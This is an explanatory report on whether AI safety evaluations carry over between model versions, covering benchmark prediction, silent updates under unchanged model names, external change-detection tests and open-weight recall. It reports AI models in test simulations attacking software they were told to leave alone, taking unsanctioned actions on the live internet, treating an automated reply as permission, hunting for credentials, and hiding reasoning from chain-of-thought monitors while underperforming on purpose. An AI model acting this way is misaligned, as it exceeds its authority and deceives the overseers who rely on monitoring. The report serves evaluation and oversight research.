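A developer that drops a promised test of an old model and points to its tests of the new one is assuming that the two models would give similar results. People who still want the late test finished often assume the same thing, because they expect the new model to share the old one's flaws. The assumption is fairly reliable for scores on tests of general ability, but much less so for unsafe behaviour, where a new model can be better than its predecessor in some respects and worse in others.

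### What has to stay the same

A safety result describes a model in a particular setup, and a new release can change any part of that setup:

- The base model, which comes out of the first and largest stage of training, on a vast amount of text. Most of a model's knowledge comes from this stage, so a new base model can bring new dangerous abilities.
- Later training, in which the developer teaches the model to follow instructions, refuse some requests and carry out long tasks. A developer can redo this stage on the same base model and get quite different behaviour.
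- Safeguards outside the model, such as filters that block dangerous requests.
- Tools and computing power, since a model that can run code or reason for longer may succeed where it would otherwise fail.
- Conditions of use, including the instructions the model receives and the work people give it.

Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, asks more formally whether evidence about observed cases justifies a claim about particular unobserved ones. He calls this projectibility, a term from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Goodman pointed out that every emerald seen so far fits both the claim that emeralds are green and the claim that they are "grue", meaning green if first examined before a certain future date and blue otherwise. The observations alone don't determine which claim to extend to the next emerald. Similarly, a model that refuses every dangerous request in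 a test may refuse dangerous requests in general, or only those worded like the ones in the test. A successor with different training could fit one description and not the other.

For a result to carry over, Reynolds requires the old and new situations to match in five respects: the object under test, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. Where they differ, somebody has to supply separate evidence that the difference doesn't matter. Suppose the developer of Tern 2, the imaginary model from earlier, finishes its trial with novices and wants to apply the result to Tern 3. The participants, tasks and scoring could all be the same, but the object and the period have changed. The developer would need more evidence than the shared name, which a smaller trial of Tern 3 could provide.

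### Predicting a new model's scores

The best evidence that results carry over comes from ordinary benchmarks. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected 2,604 published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which cover just under a quarter of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Where several models had scores on the same benchmarks, two numbers per model explained over 90% of the variation. The first roughly measures general ability, and the second separates models that lean towards coding and long documents from those that lean towards web search and competition mathematics.

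Their program, BenchPress, uses this pattern to fill in missing scores:

1. It converts each percentage score *s* to log(*s*/(100 − *s*)), which stretches differences near 0 and 100. Going from 90% to 95% then counts for nearly four times as much as going from 50% to 55%.
2. It puts all benchmarks on a common scale by subtracting each benchmark's average and dividing by its standard deviation.
3. It predicts the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* with the formula below.
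4. It reverses the first two steps to turn the prediction back into a percentage.

x(m, b) = μ + α(m) + β(b) + u₁(m)v₁(b) + u₂(m)v₂(b)

Here μ is the overall average, α is how far the model is above or below that average, and β is how far the benchmark is above or below it. The last two terms correct for models that are unusually good or bad at particular kinds of test. BenchPress fits *u* and *v* to the known scores, with a penalty for large values.

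The most relevant trial covered 27 models released up to GPT-5.1. For each model, Zeng and Papailiopoulos trained the program only on models released before it, gave the program a few of the new model's scores, chosen at random, and had it predict the rest.

| Known scores for the new model | Median error, in points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9.20 |
| 5 | 4.83 |
| 10 | 2.57 |

An error of about five points is respectable, since different test software alone can change a published score by more than that. But the figure for ten known scores understates the error, because the researchers counted each known score as a prediction with zero error. If a model has 25 scores and ten are known, the median of the 25 errors is only the third smallest of the fifteen real ones. This hardly matters with one known score, so part of the improvement down the table comes from counting more zeros.

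Old models alone are not enough, either. The prediction error is much larger with one score from the new model than with five, and the researchers conclude that a small test of the new model helps more than adding old models. Hiding every other model from the same developer did not clearly make predictions worse, though one of the two measures narrowly missed the threshold for significance. Hiding other models with very similar scores did make predictions worse. For general ability, then, a predecessor seems to be informative because it performs similarly, and a rival's model that performs similarly may be nearly as informative.

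Most of the scores measure capability in areas such as mathematics, coding, tool use and factual knowledge, rather than unsafe behaviour. A benchmark labelled "Safety" was among the five with the weakest link to general ability. The method might help with a lapsed test of a dangerous ability, because such a test also measures capability. It helps much less in predicting whether a model will lie, obey hidden instructions or exceed its authority, since a more capable model could do any of these more or less often. Zeng and Papailiopoulos warn that a predictable benchmark may still be worth running to see where a model fails.

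### Jumps in ability

Even for abilities, the predecessor's score can be a poor guide. On the UK AISI's expert-level hacking tasks, GPT-5.4 had an average pass rate of 52.4% and GPT-5.5 had 71.4%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Using the older result as an estimate for the newer model, released seven weeks later, would have given a figure 19 percentage points too low.

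Models can also change unevenly. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) compares scores on a coding benchmark and a science reasoning benchmark for 34 models from ten developers. The two scores generally rise together (correlation 0.72), so the paper fits a line that predicts a model's reasoning score from its coding score and measures how far each model departs from it.

Some departures from the line were large. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, which belong to the same generation, scored 79.6 and 80.8 on coding but 74.1 and 91.3 on reasoning. Across generations, DeepSeek's models moved from 11.2 points above the line with V2.5 to 4.7 below it with V3.2. GPT-5.4 moved by 7.8 points when it had more computing power to answer with, so a result can fail to carry over even when the model's weights stay the same.

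Amin's explanations are less convincing than his measurements. He argues that changes from the first stage of training persist, while changes from later training soon reverse. His example of a reversal is Anthropic's "recovery" from Sonnet 4.6 to Opus 4.6, but Opus 4.6 came out twelve days before Sonnet 4.6. His example of a lasting change is DeepSeek, whose V4 Pro then went back above the line. The samples are also small, with only one model each from five developers and four to ten models behind each developer's trend. He estimates that a new model could land up to 16.2 points from the line without being unusual, and each of the departures above falls within that range.

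### Safety results that improve and worsen

Safeguards often improve. In December 2025 the UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* described a roughly 40-fold increase in the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules. The time rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models. Judging the newer model by an old report of a ten-minute jailbreak would have made it look far weaker than it was.

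Other results worsened in newer versions. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research centre Simula, identifies three regressions that Anthropic reported. AISI's tests found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Mythos 5 and its safeguards were also less effective against prompt injection, and the model handled the risk of self-harm less well. A sevenfold increase can start from a very low rate, so the figure is better evidence that the model got worse than that it is dangerous. Simula adds that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 contains comparable regressions, and criticises Anthropic for reporting its own quietly beneath a reassuring headline.

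#### GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra

Several people tested both of these OpenAI flagships, which makes comparing them unusually informative. On 28 September 2026, AISI reported that during simulated security tests, GPT-6 Astra attacked software outside the test's scope, unasked, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra still completed an attack occasionally when AISI rewrote the instructions to spell out what was in scope.

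AISI had tested Astra before its release, with the filters that normally block hacking switched off, so the figures do not describe what customers would see. The models may also have detected that the environment was simulated and behaved differently as a result. Part of the gap could come from a difference in skill, since a less capable model may start an attack and fail to finish it, although AISI found more unsanctioned activity by Astra generally.

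The three percentages would fit 14, 3 and 0 runs out of 48. If AISI did run each model 48 times, the gap between Astra and Sol is unlikely to be due to chance. But a model with a true rate of 6% would have about a one in twenty chance of completing no attacks in 48 runs, so GPT-5.5's zero would be only weak evidence that it was safer than Sol.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day the rollout began, reached a more favourable conclusion. It described Astra as better aligned than Sol, meaning that it kept more reliably to what its developers and users intended, and more resistant to jailbreaks and prompt injection. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. But *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the software security company Socket, notes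 that Astra was flagged more often for searching for credentials.

| Measure | Which model did better |
|---|---|
| Unrequested attacks in AISI's simulation | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Serious flags in OpenAI's coding tasks | GPT-6 Astra |
| Searching for credentials in those tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Resistance to jailbreaks and prompt injection | GPT-6 Astra |
| Ease of monitoring the model's reasoning | GPT-5.6 Sol |

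AISI's and OpenAI's findings are compatible because the conditions were very different. Serious flags were rare in OpenAI's tasks, at about one in 1,600 for Astra, while AISI had built a situation in which an attack was a real possibility. A model can behave better in ordinary work and worse in an unusual situation, and a single overall score would hide this. Reynolds cites an experiment in which adding irrelevant text to test questions changed the typical average score by less than one point, because gains and losses mostly cancelled out, even though scores on individual questions moved by nearly seven points on average.

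The table also suggests that testing a successor may not make up for a missed test of the earlier version. If nobody had tested Sol, anyone judging it by Astra's results would have overestimated both its resistance to prompt injection and its tendency to make unrequested attacks.

#### Why an unchanged safeguard may need a new test

OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading their chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers. It found that Astra was better than Sol at controlling this text and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in an evaluation without being caught. These findings come mostly from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, so they are better evidence of its abilities than of its usual behavior.

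Reynolds illustrates why this matters with lawyers who check drafts written by AI systems. The lawyers catch 90% of defects on average. But the stronger systems mostly err by leaving out relevant cases, which is hard to spot, while the weaker ones mostly err by inventing cases, which is easy to spot. The 90% figure is therefore too high for the strongest system, even though the lawyers and their instructions are the same.

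A monitor can fail in the same way. Suppose an old model misbehaves in 2% of tasks and the monitor misses 10% of those cases, so that 0.2% of tasks contain misbehaviour nobody catches. The new model misbehaves in only 1% of tasks, but the monitor misses 40% of its cases. The uncaught share has doubled to 0.4%. An evaluator who measured the new model's behaviour and reused the old figure for the monitor would have estimated 0.1%. (All these numbers are invented.)

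### A late warning that would have helped

If OpenAI had promised to test GPT-5.6 Sol for unrequested attacks by mid-August 2026 but had published the result on 20 September, the report would have appeared 17 days after OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra. It would have given the 6.3% figure from AISI's simulation.

Sol's rate of 6.3% would have been a badly wrong estimate for Astra, whose rate was more than four times higher, but it would have been a very useful warning. An evaluator who read it could have run the same simulation on Astra. At Astra's rate of 29.2%, nine runs would have given about a 95% chance of seeing at least one completed attack. Finding the behaviour in Sol with the same confidence would have taken about 47 runs. The slow part of the work, discovering what to look for and building a test for it, would already have been done for the older model.

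Earlier in 2026, AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times across several models and discovered that agents in ten of the runs had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet. Of the 19 such actions it catalogued, 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from GPT-5.6 Sol, which was running without its hacking filters. When AISI published the Astra results, it concluded that information from earlier incidents is valuable for assessing how models behave. A finding can evidently help with another company's model as well as with a direct successor. But AISI also cautioned that evaluators have to find kinds of failure that no earlier model has shown, and called this an open problem. Astra, for instance, often asked for permission before attacking, which GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never did, and sometimes took an automated reply as approval.

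### A clean result that would have misled

Zero Energy is an example of the opposite case. AISI built this simulated company network without planting an attack route, and the models had to take control of a protected part of it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12.

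AISI published these results together in December 2026. If it had published Sol's alone in August, a company with similar defences might have concluded that AI agents could not yet get through them and postponed its security work until the following year. The result would have been correct for Sol, but on 3 September, 69 days after previewing Sol, OpenAI began rolling out a model that could pass the test every time.

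A score of zero is especially risky to carry forward to the next version because it doesn't show how close the model came to succeeding. A model stuck at the first step and one stuck at the last would both score zero. Evaluators could reduce this problem by reporting how far each model got, or how its progress changed with a larger budget.

The test has serious limits as a guide to real networks. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The network was also small and had none of the cloud services that most organisations use. These limits matter less for the comparison between models if Sol faced the same setup. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the test did not prove AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation, but still told organisations to revisit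 their risk assessments.

### What evaluators can reuse

Reynolds accepts that developers release models too often for evaluators to start from scratch each time. In his view, an update reopens only the parts of the argument it affects. Evaluators can often keep the task definitions, the rules for choosing cases, the reference answers, the scoring procedure, and any evidence about unchanged parts of the system. Claims about what the model produces need new evidence when the tested build "changes materially". How much retesting is needed depends on the stakes, how much outsiders know about the change, and how broad the claim is.

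Developers already rerun some old tests on new models. OpenAI, for example, tested GPT-6 Astra with jailbreaks from earlier testing periods. Software engineers call this practice regression testing.

A trial with human participants could save even more. In the trial of Tern 2, some novices would work with the model and others without any AI. The results of the group without AI don't depend on the model, so if the developer recruited similar people and set the same tasks for Tern 3, it could reuse those results and run only the group that uses the new model. A developer that abandons the Tern 2 trial halfway loses these reusable results as well as the result for Tern 2.

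Reynolds's rule is hard to apply because someone must decide what counts as a material change. The developer knows most about what it changed, but it also pays for the retest. A spot check, meaning a few runs of the old safety test on the new model, may quickly reveal a large change, as it would have with Astra. Ability scores would be a poor substitute because behaviour can get worse while ability improves. A clean spot check rules out only fairly common problems. Nine runs without an attack would still be quite likely if the model attacked in 6% of all runs.

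Reynolds argues that customers should rely on the old evidence only for a narrower or conditional claim if the provider doesn't let them stay on a fixed version of the model or doesn't explain what it has changed. He adds that in some cases models change too quickly for the intended use to be practical.

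## How to tell which model was tested

To judge whether an old result still applies, people need to know which model was tested and which one they are using now. Outsiders often can't find out either. The developer of Tern 2 could change the model several times before the promised test was due and keep calling it Tern 2. The test might then cover a model that nobody had used in the first month, and anyone checking for a report on "Tern 2" would still mark the promise as kept.

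### What can change under one name

A provider can change any of the following while customers go on using the same name:

- The weights. On 29 January 2026 Together AI, which hosts other companies' models, began answering requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters with a different model twice that size. It recorded the switch in its public changelog, where Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, found an explanation for a change they had detected from outside.
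- The system prompt, meaning the instructions a provider adds to every conversation. The version of Grok on the social network X ran with altered instructions on three occasions in 2025. xAI and its staff blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the third.
- The safety classifiers. Microsoft's Azure service adds a content filter by default that OpenAI's own API doesn't have, so the same GPT-5 model can respond differently on the two services.
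- The routing. In 2025 some requests to Claude went to misconfigured servers. This and other infrastructure bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at the peak, and it took weeks for anyone to detect them.
- The numerical precision. A host can store the weights with fewer digits, which is called quantization. It makes the model cheaper to run and can change its answers.

The customer's settings matter too. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained a small open-weight model on medical advice and gradually raised the share that was subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, the same weights gave steadily worse answers as that share rose.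 Kaplan caused this change deliberately, so the result doesn't show that commercial models have the same problem, but it is a good reason for evaluators to report the reasoning setting along with the model's name.

Results from an API test may also not apply to the chatbot that most people use. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) held 56 long conversations with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, in which another model played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. They tested both models on the ChatGPT website and through the API, using the model names that OpenAI provides for testing its chat models. Behaviour such as flattery and encouraging delusions was nearly twice as intense in ChatGPT-4o through the API as on the website. ChatGPT-4o also referred users to outside help 40 times as often on the website as through the API. The differences for ChatGPT-5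 were smaller and in the opposite direction.

They also found that ChatGPT-5's behaviour reversed completely between two tests run two months apart through the same API name, `gpt-5-chat-latest`. The word "latest" indicates that the model behind the name may change. The sample was small, with 14 conversations for each model and route. But readers of a safety report that gave only that name would not know which of the two results to expect.

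### The Silent Updates Scorecard

Abraham and Bucknall call a change silent if it materially affects what users see and the provider doesn't disclose it. Their scorecard measures how much outsiders can learn about such changes at nine companies that serve their own models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. They used only public documents and ordinary API access. The scorecard has 29 questions worth a total of 37 points, and the average score was 16.4. OpenAI scored highest with 23 and Meta lowest with 8.

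The answers most relevant to a promised evaluation are these:

| What outsiders can find | Providers, out of 9 |
|---|---|
| Model names with a version or date | 9 |
| Safety results expressed as numbers | 7 |
| A documented name that customers can pin to one snapshot | 5 |
| A list of the snapshots that aliases currently point to | 2 |
| A safety report that names the exact snapshot tested | 1, partly |
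| A way to match an API response to the evaluation of that snapshot | 0 |

Most of these companies do test their models and publish the results, so the low numbers at the bottom of the table come from poor labelling. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, for example, gives detailed safety scores for `gpt-5-thinking` and `gpt-5-main`, but doesn't explain how those names correspond to `gpt-5-2025-08-07`, a snapshot customers can request. An outsider could guess that OpenAI tested this snapshot, since its date is the day GPT-5 came out. That guess may well be right, but OpenAI could have made it unnecessary by adding one line to the card.

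Anthropic is the provider that partly identifies which model it tested. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 says the company ran its evaluations on the final released snapshot. But for some dangerous abilities, the card reports the highest score among several internal snapshots, including some without safeguards. This is a cautious way to estimate the worst case, but it means some scores don't describe the model customers receive.

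The zero in the last row reflects a demanding standard. An API response usually includes a model name, but the provider supplies it, and outsiders can't check that the weights, system prompt and filters behind it are the ones in the safety report. The provider's word would often be enough for tracking promises. The more practical problem is that eight of the nine providers don't name the snapshot they tested.

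#### Ten releases under one name

The model behind an alias can change often. Abraham and Bucknall counted ten documented releases behind DeepSeek's alias `deepseek-chat` in nineteen months, or roughly one every two months. A developer that promised to evaluate "`deepseek-chat`" within six months could have tested any of about three models and claimed to have kept its promise.

DeepSeek listed these changes in its release notes, so a careful customer could have worked out which version `deepseek-chat` referred to on a given day. But someone who had only read an evaluation of `deepseek-chat` and found that the name still worked would have had no reason to check.

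Release notes are also less helpful for smaller changes. Eight of the nine providers publish them, but mostly to announce new models and prices, and only two flag changes that affect safety. Chatbots are even harder to track, because none of the seven providers that run both a chatbot and an API discloses which dated snapshot the chatbot uses.

#### How far to trust the scorecard

One person did all the scoring. The co-author then checked whether the evidence supported each score, but didn't score the companies independently. The paper also gives two different counts of providers that document changes in the behaviour of existing versions, four of nine in the text and three in the code next to it. The discrepancy doesn't affect the figures in the table above.

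Because the scorecard covers only public evidence, a company could keep excellent internal records and still get a low score. For part of the study, Meta's API was available only as a preview or through a waiting list, which limited what the researchers could check. The researchers say that a low score is not evidence of misconduct.

The researchers also found that six of the nine providers have terms of service that could discourage outsiders from testing their models. Cohere explicitly prohibits benchmarking. The other five restrict using their services to build competing products, and it is debatable whether that covers independent safety tests. The researchers counted these clauses as restrictions on testing, which is a strict but plausible reading. In July 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under such a clause, and benchmarking was among its concerns, according to press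 reports.

### Detecting a change from outside

Where the provider's documents don't help, outsiders can compare the model's answers at different times. The best-known early attempt, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on the same questions. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime from composite numbers fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. The share of sensitive questions it answered directly fell from 21% to 5%, while for GPT-3.5 that share rose from 2% to 8%.

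The study is weak evidence that ChatGPT changed secretly or got worse, though people often cite it for both claims. It compared two known snapshots, which OpenAI had labelled with different dates. The drop on prime numbers is also less dramatic than it looks, because by June GPT-4 was calling almost every number composite, which scores about 50% when half the numbers are prime. The share of its programs that ran as submitted fell from 52% to 10%, largely because it had started adding formatting marks around the code. With the extra text removed, the June version scored 70%, compared with 52% for the March version.

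Chen and colleagues also compared the change between versions with the variation within each version, an approach later studies built on. On a survey of opinions, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers changed between March and June. When they ran each version twice, only 2.8% of answers differed between runs in March and 7.0% in June. The change between versions was therefore much larger than the models' ordinary variation.

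#### One test, step by step

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) turned this kind of comparison into a formal test. An auditor could use it to check whether a hosting company is really serving the Llama model that Meta published.

1. The auditor chooses some prompts. The researchers used 25 short extracts from Wikipedia, in five languages, and asked the model to continue each one.
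2. The auditor collects about ten continuations of each prompt from the service, and ten more from a reference copy, which in this case is Meta's published weights running on the auditor's own computer.
3. For any two continuations of the same prompt, the auditor counts the positions where both have the same token (a word or part of a word). This count measures how similar they are.
4. The auditor averages the count for pairs within the reference set (A), pairs within the service's set (B), and pairs with one continuation from each set (C). The distance between the sets is D = A + B − 2C.
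5. The auditor mixes all the continuations together, deals them at random into two new sets, and calculates D again. Doing this 1,000 times shows how large D tends to be by chance alone.

If both sets come from the same model, a continuation should resemble the other set as closely as it resembles its own, so A, B and C will be about equal and D will be close to zero. Suppose instead that A is 6, B is 7 and C is 4. Then D is 6 + 7 − 8 = 5. If only 3 of the 1,000 random deals give a distance of 5 or more, chance is a poor explanation, and the auditor can conclude that the service differs from the reference copy. (These figures are invented.)

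In simulations that allowed a 5% false-alarm rate, the test detected a typical alteration, such as quantization or a hidden watermark in the text, 77.4% of the time. It nearly always detected when an entirely different model had been substituted, although it was less reliable when both models came from the Llama family.

The researchers then tested 31 endpoints (each is one model served by one company) in the summer of 2024. Eleven differed from Meta's weights, while a 1% false alarm rate would produce less than one such result on average. Each audit cost under a dollar. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed, but the researchers disclose this and say that none of the companies knew the results before publication.

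The test was less successful in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), where it detected quantization of smaller models less than 20% of the time, and usually close to 5%, no better than the usual false alarm rate. Running two copies of the same model on different software could also produce a large distance between them. A positive result is therefore stronger evidence that something differs than that the host has swapped the model.

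#### Cheaper ways to keep watch

A service could change many times between yearly checks, so researchers have looked for tests cheap enough to run every hour. One method uses log probabilities, which show how likely each possible next token was under the model. Only some services provide them. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent each endpoint the single letter "x" every hour and compared the probabilities for the first token of the reply. They estimate the cost at 14 cents a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1's prices, against $146 for the test with Wikipedia extracts.

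The other method works even when a service returns only text. It uses prompts for which two next tokens are almost equally likely. At the least random setting, a tiny change to the model breaks the tie, so a prompt that used to produce both tokens starts producing only one.

| Method | Endpoints watched | Period | Suspected changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities | 189 | More than four months in 2025 | 37 |
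| Nearly tied tokens | 53 | 23 days | 8 |

A provider's changelog directly confirms only one of the eight changes, the Mistral switch. When the researchers asked four companies about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. Some of the changes may have been harmless software or hardware updates, which these methods can't distinguish from new weights.

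The log probability results suggest that OpenAI's endpoints were unusually stable. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models and none affected OpenAI's 19 endpoints, which the researchers had watched for a combined 6.9 years. At the average rate for all providers, about six changes would be expected in that time, and the chance of seeing none would be about 0.3%. The results don't show whether other closed models were equally stable, because only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities.

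#### What these tests can miss

A harmless prompt is a poor way to detect a change in a safety filter. If a provider relaxed a filter that blocks questions about biological weapons, the model's response to the letter "x" would probably stay the same. An auditor checking that filter has to send the kind of request it is supposed to block.

Agents pose a similar difficulty, because the behavior that matters is often their choice of tool. *AgentProv* (2026) adapts the distance test by comparing how often an agent chooses each available action.

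A statistical difference can also be unimportant. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate link between the distance between two endpoints and the gap in their accuracy on coding problems. Kaplan's instrument comes closer to measuring a change in safety, because it uses repeated questions about matters such as accepting human oversight and complying with harmful requests. It first compares a model with itself to find how much variation is normal, and can then detect shifts of a few percentage points. A single overall score would have missed the changes Kaplan induced, because they were concentrated in particular kinds of behaviour.

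The hardest problem is finding something to compare the service with. Anyone can download a reference copy of an open-weight model, but for a closed model outsiders have only the answers they collected earlier. If nobody saved any answers from Tern 2 in February, no test in August can show whether it has changed since release. Evaluators could reduce this problem by saving a large set of answers when they test a model, which later auditors could use as a baseline. The evaluators should keep some prompts private, since a provider that knew them all could arrange to return the old answers.

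Auditors with more access can more easily tell which model was tested. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) notes that outside researchers and users typically see only a system's inputs and outputs, while regulators may see more. A regulator with access to the developer's files could compare the tested weights with the served ones directly.

### Providers that already use fixed identifiers

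A few providers already give models stable identities. Replicate, a hosting company, labels each deployment with a content hash, a code computed from its files. Changing even one bit of a file changes the code. Customers can still request old versions by hash, so an evaluator who records the hash can request the same version later.

A hash can show that a package hasn't changed since last year, but not that it was originally a faithful copy of the developer's model. Replicate's version of Llama 3 70B was one of the 11 endpoints that differed from Meta's weights in 2024. An outsider who can't inspect the files also has to trust Replicate to run the package that the hash describes.

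Among developers of closed models, Anthropic sets the best example by using fixed model identifiers. A promise to test the weights behind one of these identifiers would specify which model will be tested, and anyone could check whether the eventual report named the same identifier.

### What a drug's number provides

A drug's composition is part of what the regulator approves, so the maker can't quietly change the active ingredient and go on selling the tablets as the same approved product. A study that takes five years is therefore normally still about the substance patients are taking. The FDA's numbering system also records any approved changes.

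Unlike a drug's number, an alias provides neither a fixed composition nor a record. Customers can use it to access a model, but not to determine exactly what they will receive. A snapshot identifier is much better, although it usually covers only the weights. The nearest equivalent to a drug's number would cover everything that shapes the model's answers, including the system prompt, filters, routing and precision, and would change whenever the provider changed any of them.

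Requiring a full set of safety tests for every new version number would be a mistake, because a developer that discovers a jailbreak should be able to tighten its filters the same day. Abraham and Bucknall propose a more proportionate system, in which the provider logs every change to a component, updates its documentation when behaviour drifts past a set threshold, and repeats the full evaluation when abilities or refusals shift substantially. Their thresholds are only illustrations. Rotating the official test questions would help prevent providers from keeping a model stable on those questions while it drifts elsewhere, a risk Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge.

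The log is the easiest part to adopt, because a provider must already know what it is changing. If the developer of Tern 2 kept one, a report published in August could list the changes since February, and readers could decide whether the developer had tested the model it promised to test.

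## Open-weight models that cannot be recalled

A developer can log every change to a model on its own servers, but once it publishes the weights, other people can copy, alter and run the model without telling anyone. If a late evaluation then finds a serious problem, the developer can fix its own copy and warn people, but it can't make others stop using their copies.

### What a drug recall depends on

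When a manufacturer recalls a contaminated batch of tablets, pharmacists use the batch number on the pack to identify the affected tablets. The manufacturer and its wholesalers know from sales records who bought the batch, and they can stop shipping it and take back unsold stock.

A missed safety study is more likely to reveal a problem with the drug itself than with one batch. In that case the manufacturer withdraws every batch, using the same records. Even a badly run withdrawal mostly works in the end, because patients use up the remaining tablets or the tablets expire. (Implants, which stay in patients, are an exception.)

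| Task | Drug | Hosted model | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the product | Name and batch number | Model identifier | A hash identifies exact copies only |
| Find who has it | Sales records | Customer accounts | Nobody has a full list |
| Stop the supply | Manufacturer and wholesalers stop shipping | Developer switches the model off | Anyone with a copy can pass it on |
| Deal with what is left | People return it, use it up or let it expire | Customers hold no copies | Copies never run out or expire |

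Of these tasks, only identification works for weights, and only partly. Someone who has downloaded a model can compare its hash with the flawed version's, but compressing the model or training it further changes the hash, even if the flaw remains.

To withdraw a hosted model, a developer may also have to ask a few cloud companies to switch off their copies, but it knows which companies have them.

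### WizardLM-2

In mid-April 2024, researchers at Microsoft Research Asia published the weights of the language model WizardLM-2, and Microsoft deleted them a few hours later. The company requires its Deployment Safety Board to approve every model before publication, according to a news report quoted in Slashdot's *Microsoft takes down AI model published by Beijing-based researchers*. The board tests whether a model can carry out harmful tasks, such as creating violent or disturbing content.

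The researchers apologised on 16 April in a post that Android Authority reproduces. They wrote that they had "accidentally missed" toxicity testing and were completing the test quickly. They also pledged to finish it before releasing the model again, according to Teiss' *Microsoft pulls WizardLM-2 AI model due to missed toxicity testing*. The evaluation was therefore deferred, with no date set.

Microsoft removed the official copies of the model from GitHub and Hugging Face. Several people had already downloaded it, and they re-uploaded it to both sites. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* concluded that the model "effectively can never be removed from the internet". Microsoft declined to comment to the outlet.

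#### Someone else ran a toxicity test

OctoAI, a company that hosted open-weight models for paying customers, was already serving WizardLM-2 when the model was withdrawn, and continued to do so. Within days it published a toxicity test by Vijil, a company that evaluates AI systems. Vijil sent the model 9,900 provocative prompts in nine categories, such as insults and threats, and used a program to detect toxic responses.

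OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B* gives overall scores for three models, where higher is better. The overall score is the simple average of the nine category scores for two of the models, but not for the third.

| Model | Published overall score | Average of the nine categories |
|---|---|---|
| WizardLM-2 8x22B | 98.33 | 98.33 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, the base model | 89.46 | 89.46 |
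| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 92.93 | 98.49 |

On the category results, WizardLM-2 did about as well as Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, an older model from the French company Mistral, although the published scores make WizardLM-2 look clearly better. The scores do show that WizardLM-2 did considerably better on toxicity than its base model, Mixtral 8x22B. Microsoft's researchers had made WizardLM-2 by training that model further, and Mistral had published it a week earlier. So when Microsoft withdrew WizardLM-2, the more toxic base model was already free to download.

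These results suggest that WizardLM-2 might well have passed the test its makers missed. They aren't a full substitute for it, because Microsoft's board may test for more than toxic language, and each company had a commercial interest in the model or the test.

Microsoft is not known to have published its own result or released the model again. The researchers' promise to complete the test appears to have lapsed, although they had not promised to publish the result and may have finished the test privately. There is no evidence that a newer model was the reason, but Mistral released its own instruction-tuned version of Mixtral 8x22B that same week, which gave people an alternative to waiting for Microsoft's.

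An overdue test of a hosted model counts as lapsed once the developer retires the model, but there is no such cutoff for an open-weight model. Anyone with a copy of WizardLM-2 and suitable hardware can still test it, which is an advantage over a closed model whose developer has lost interest.

#### Withdrawals since then

No developer is publicly known to have withdrawn open weights in 2025 or 2026 because it had missed a safety test. This is only weak evidence that developers have stopped missing tests, since they have little reason to withdraw a model as Microsoft did with WizardLM-2. OctoAI observed that the withdrawal led to a surge of interest in WizardLM-2, with Reddit users asking for a model they presumed was toxic. A developer that discovers a missed test today might reasonably leave the weights up and run the test quietly.

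### Mistral Large 4

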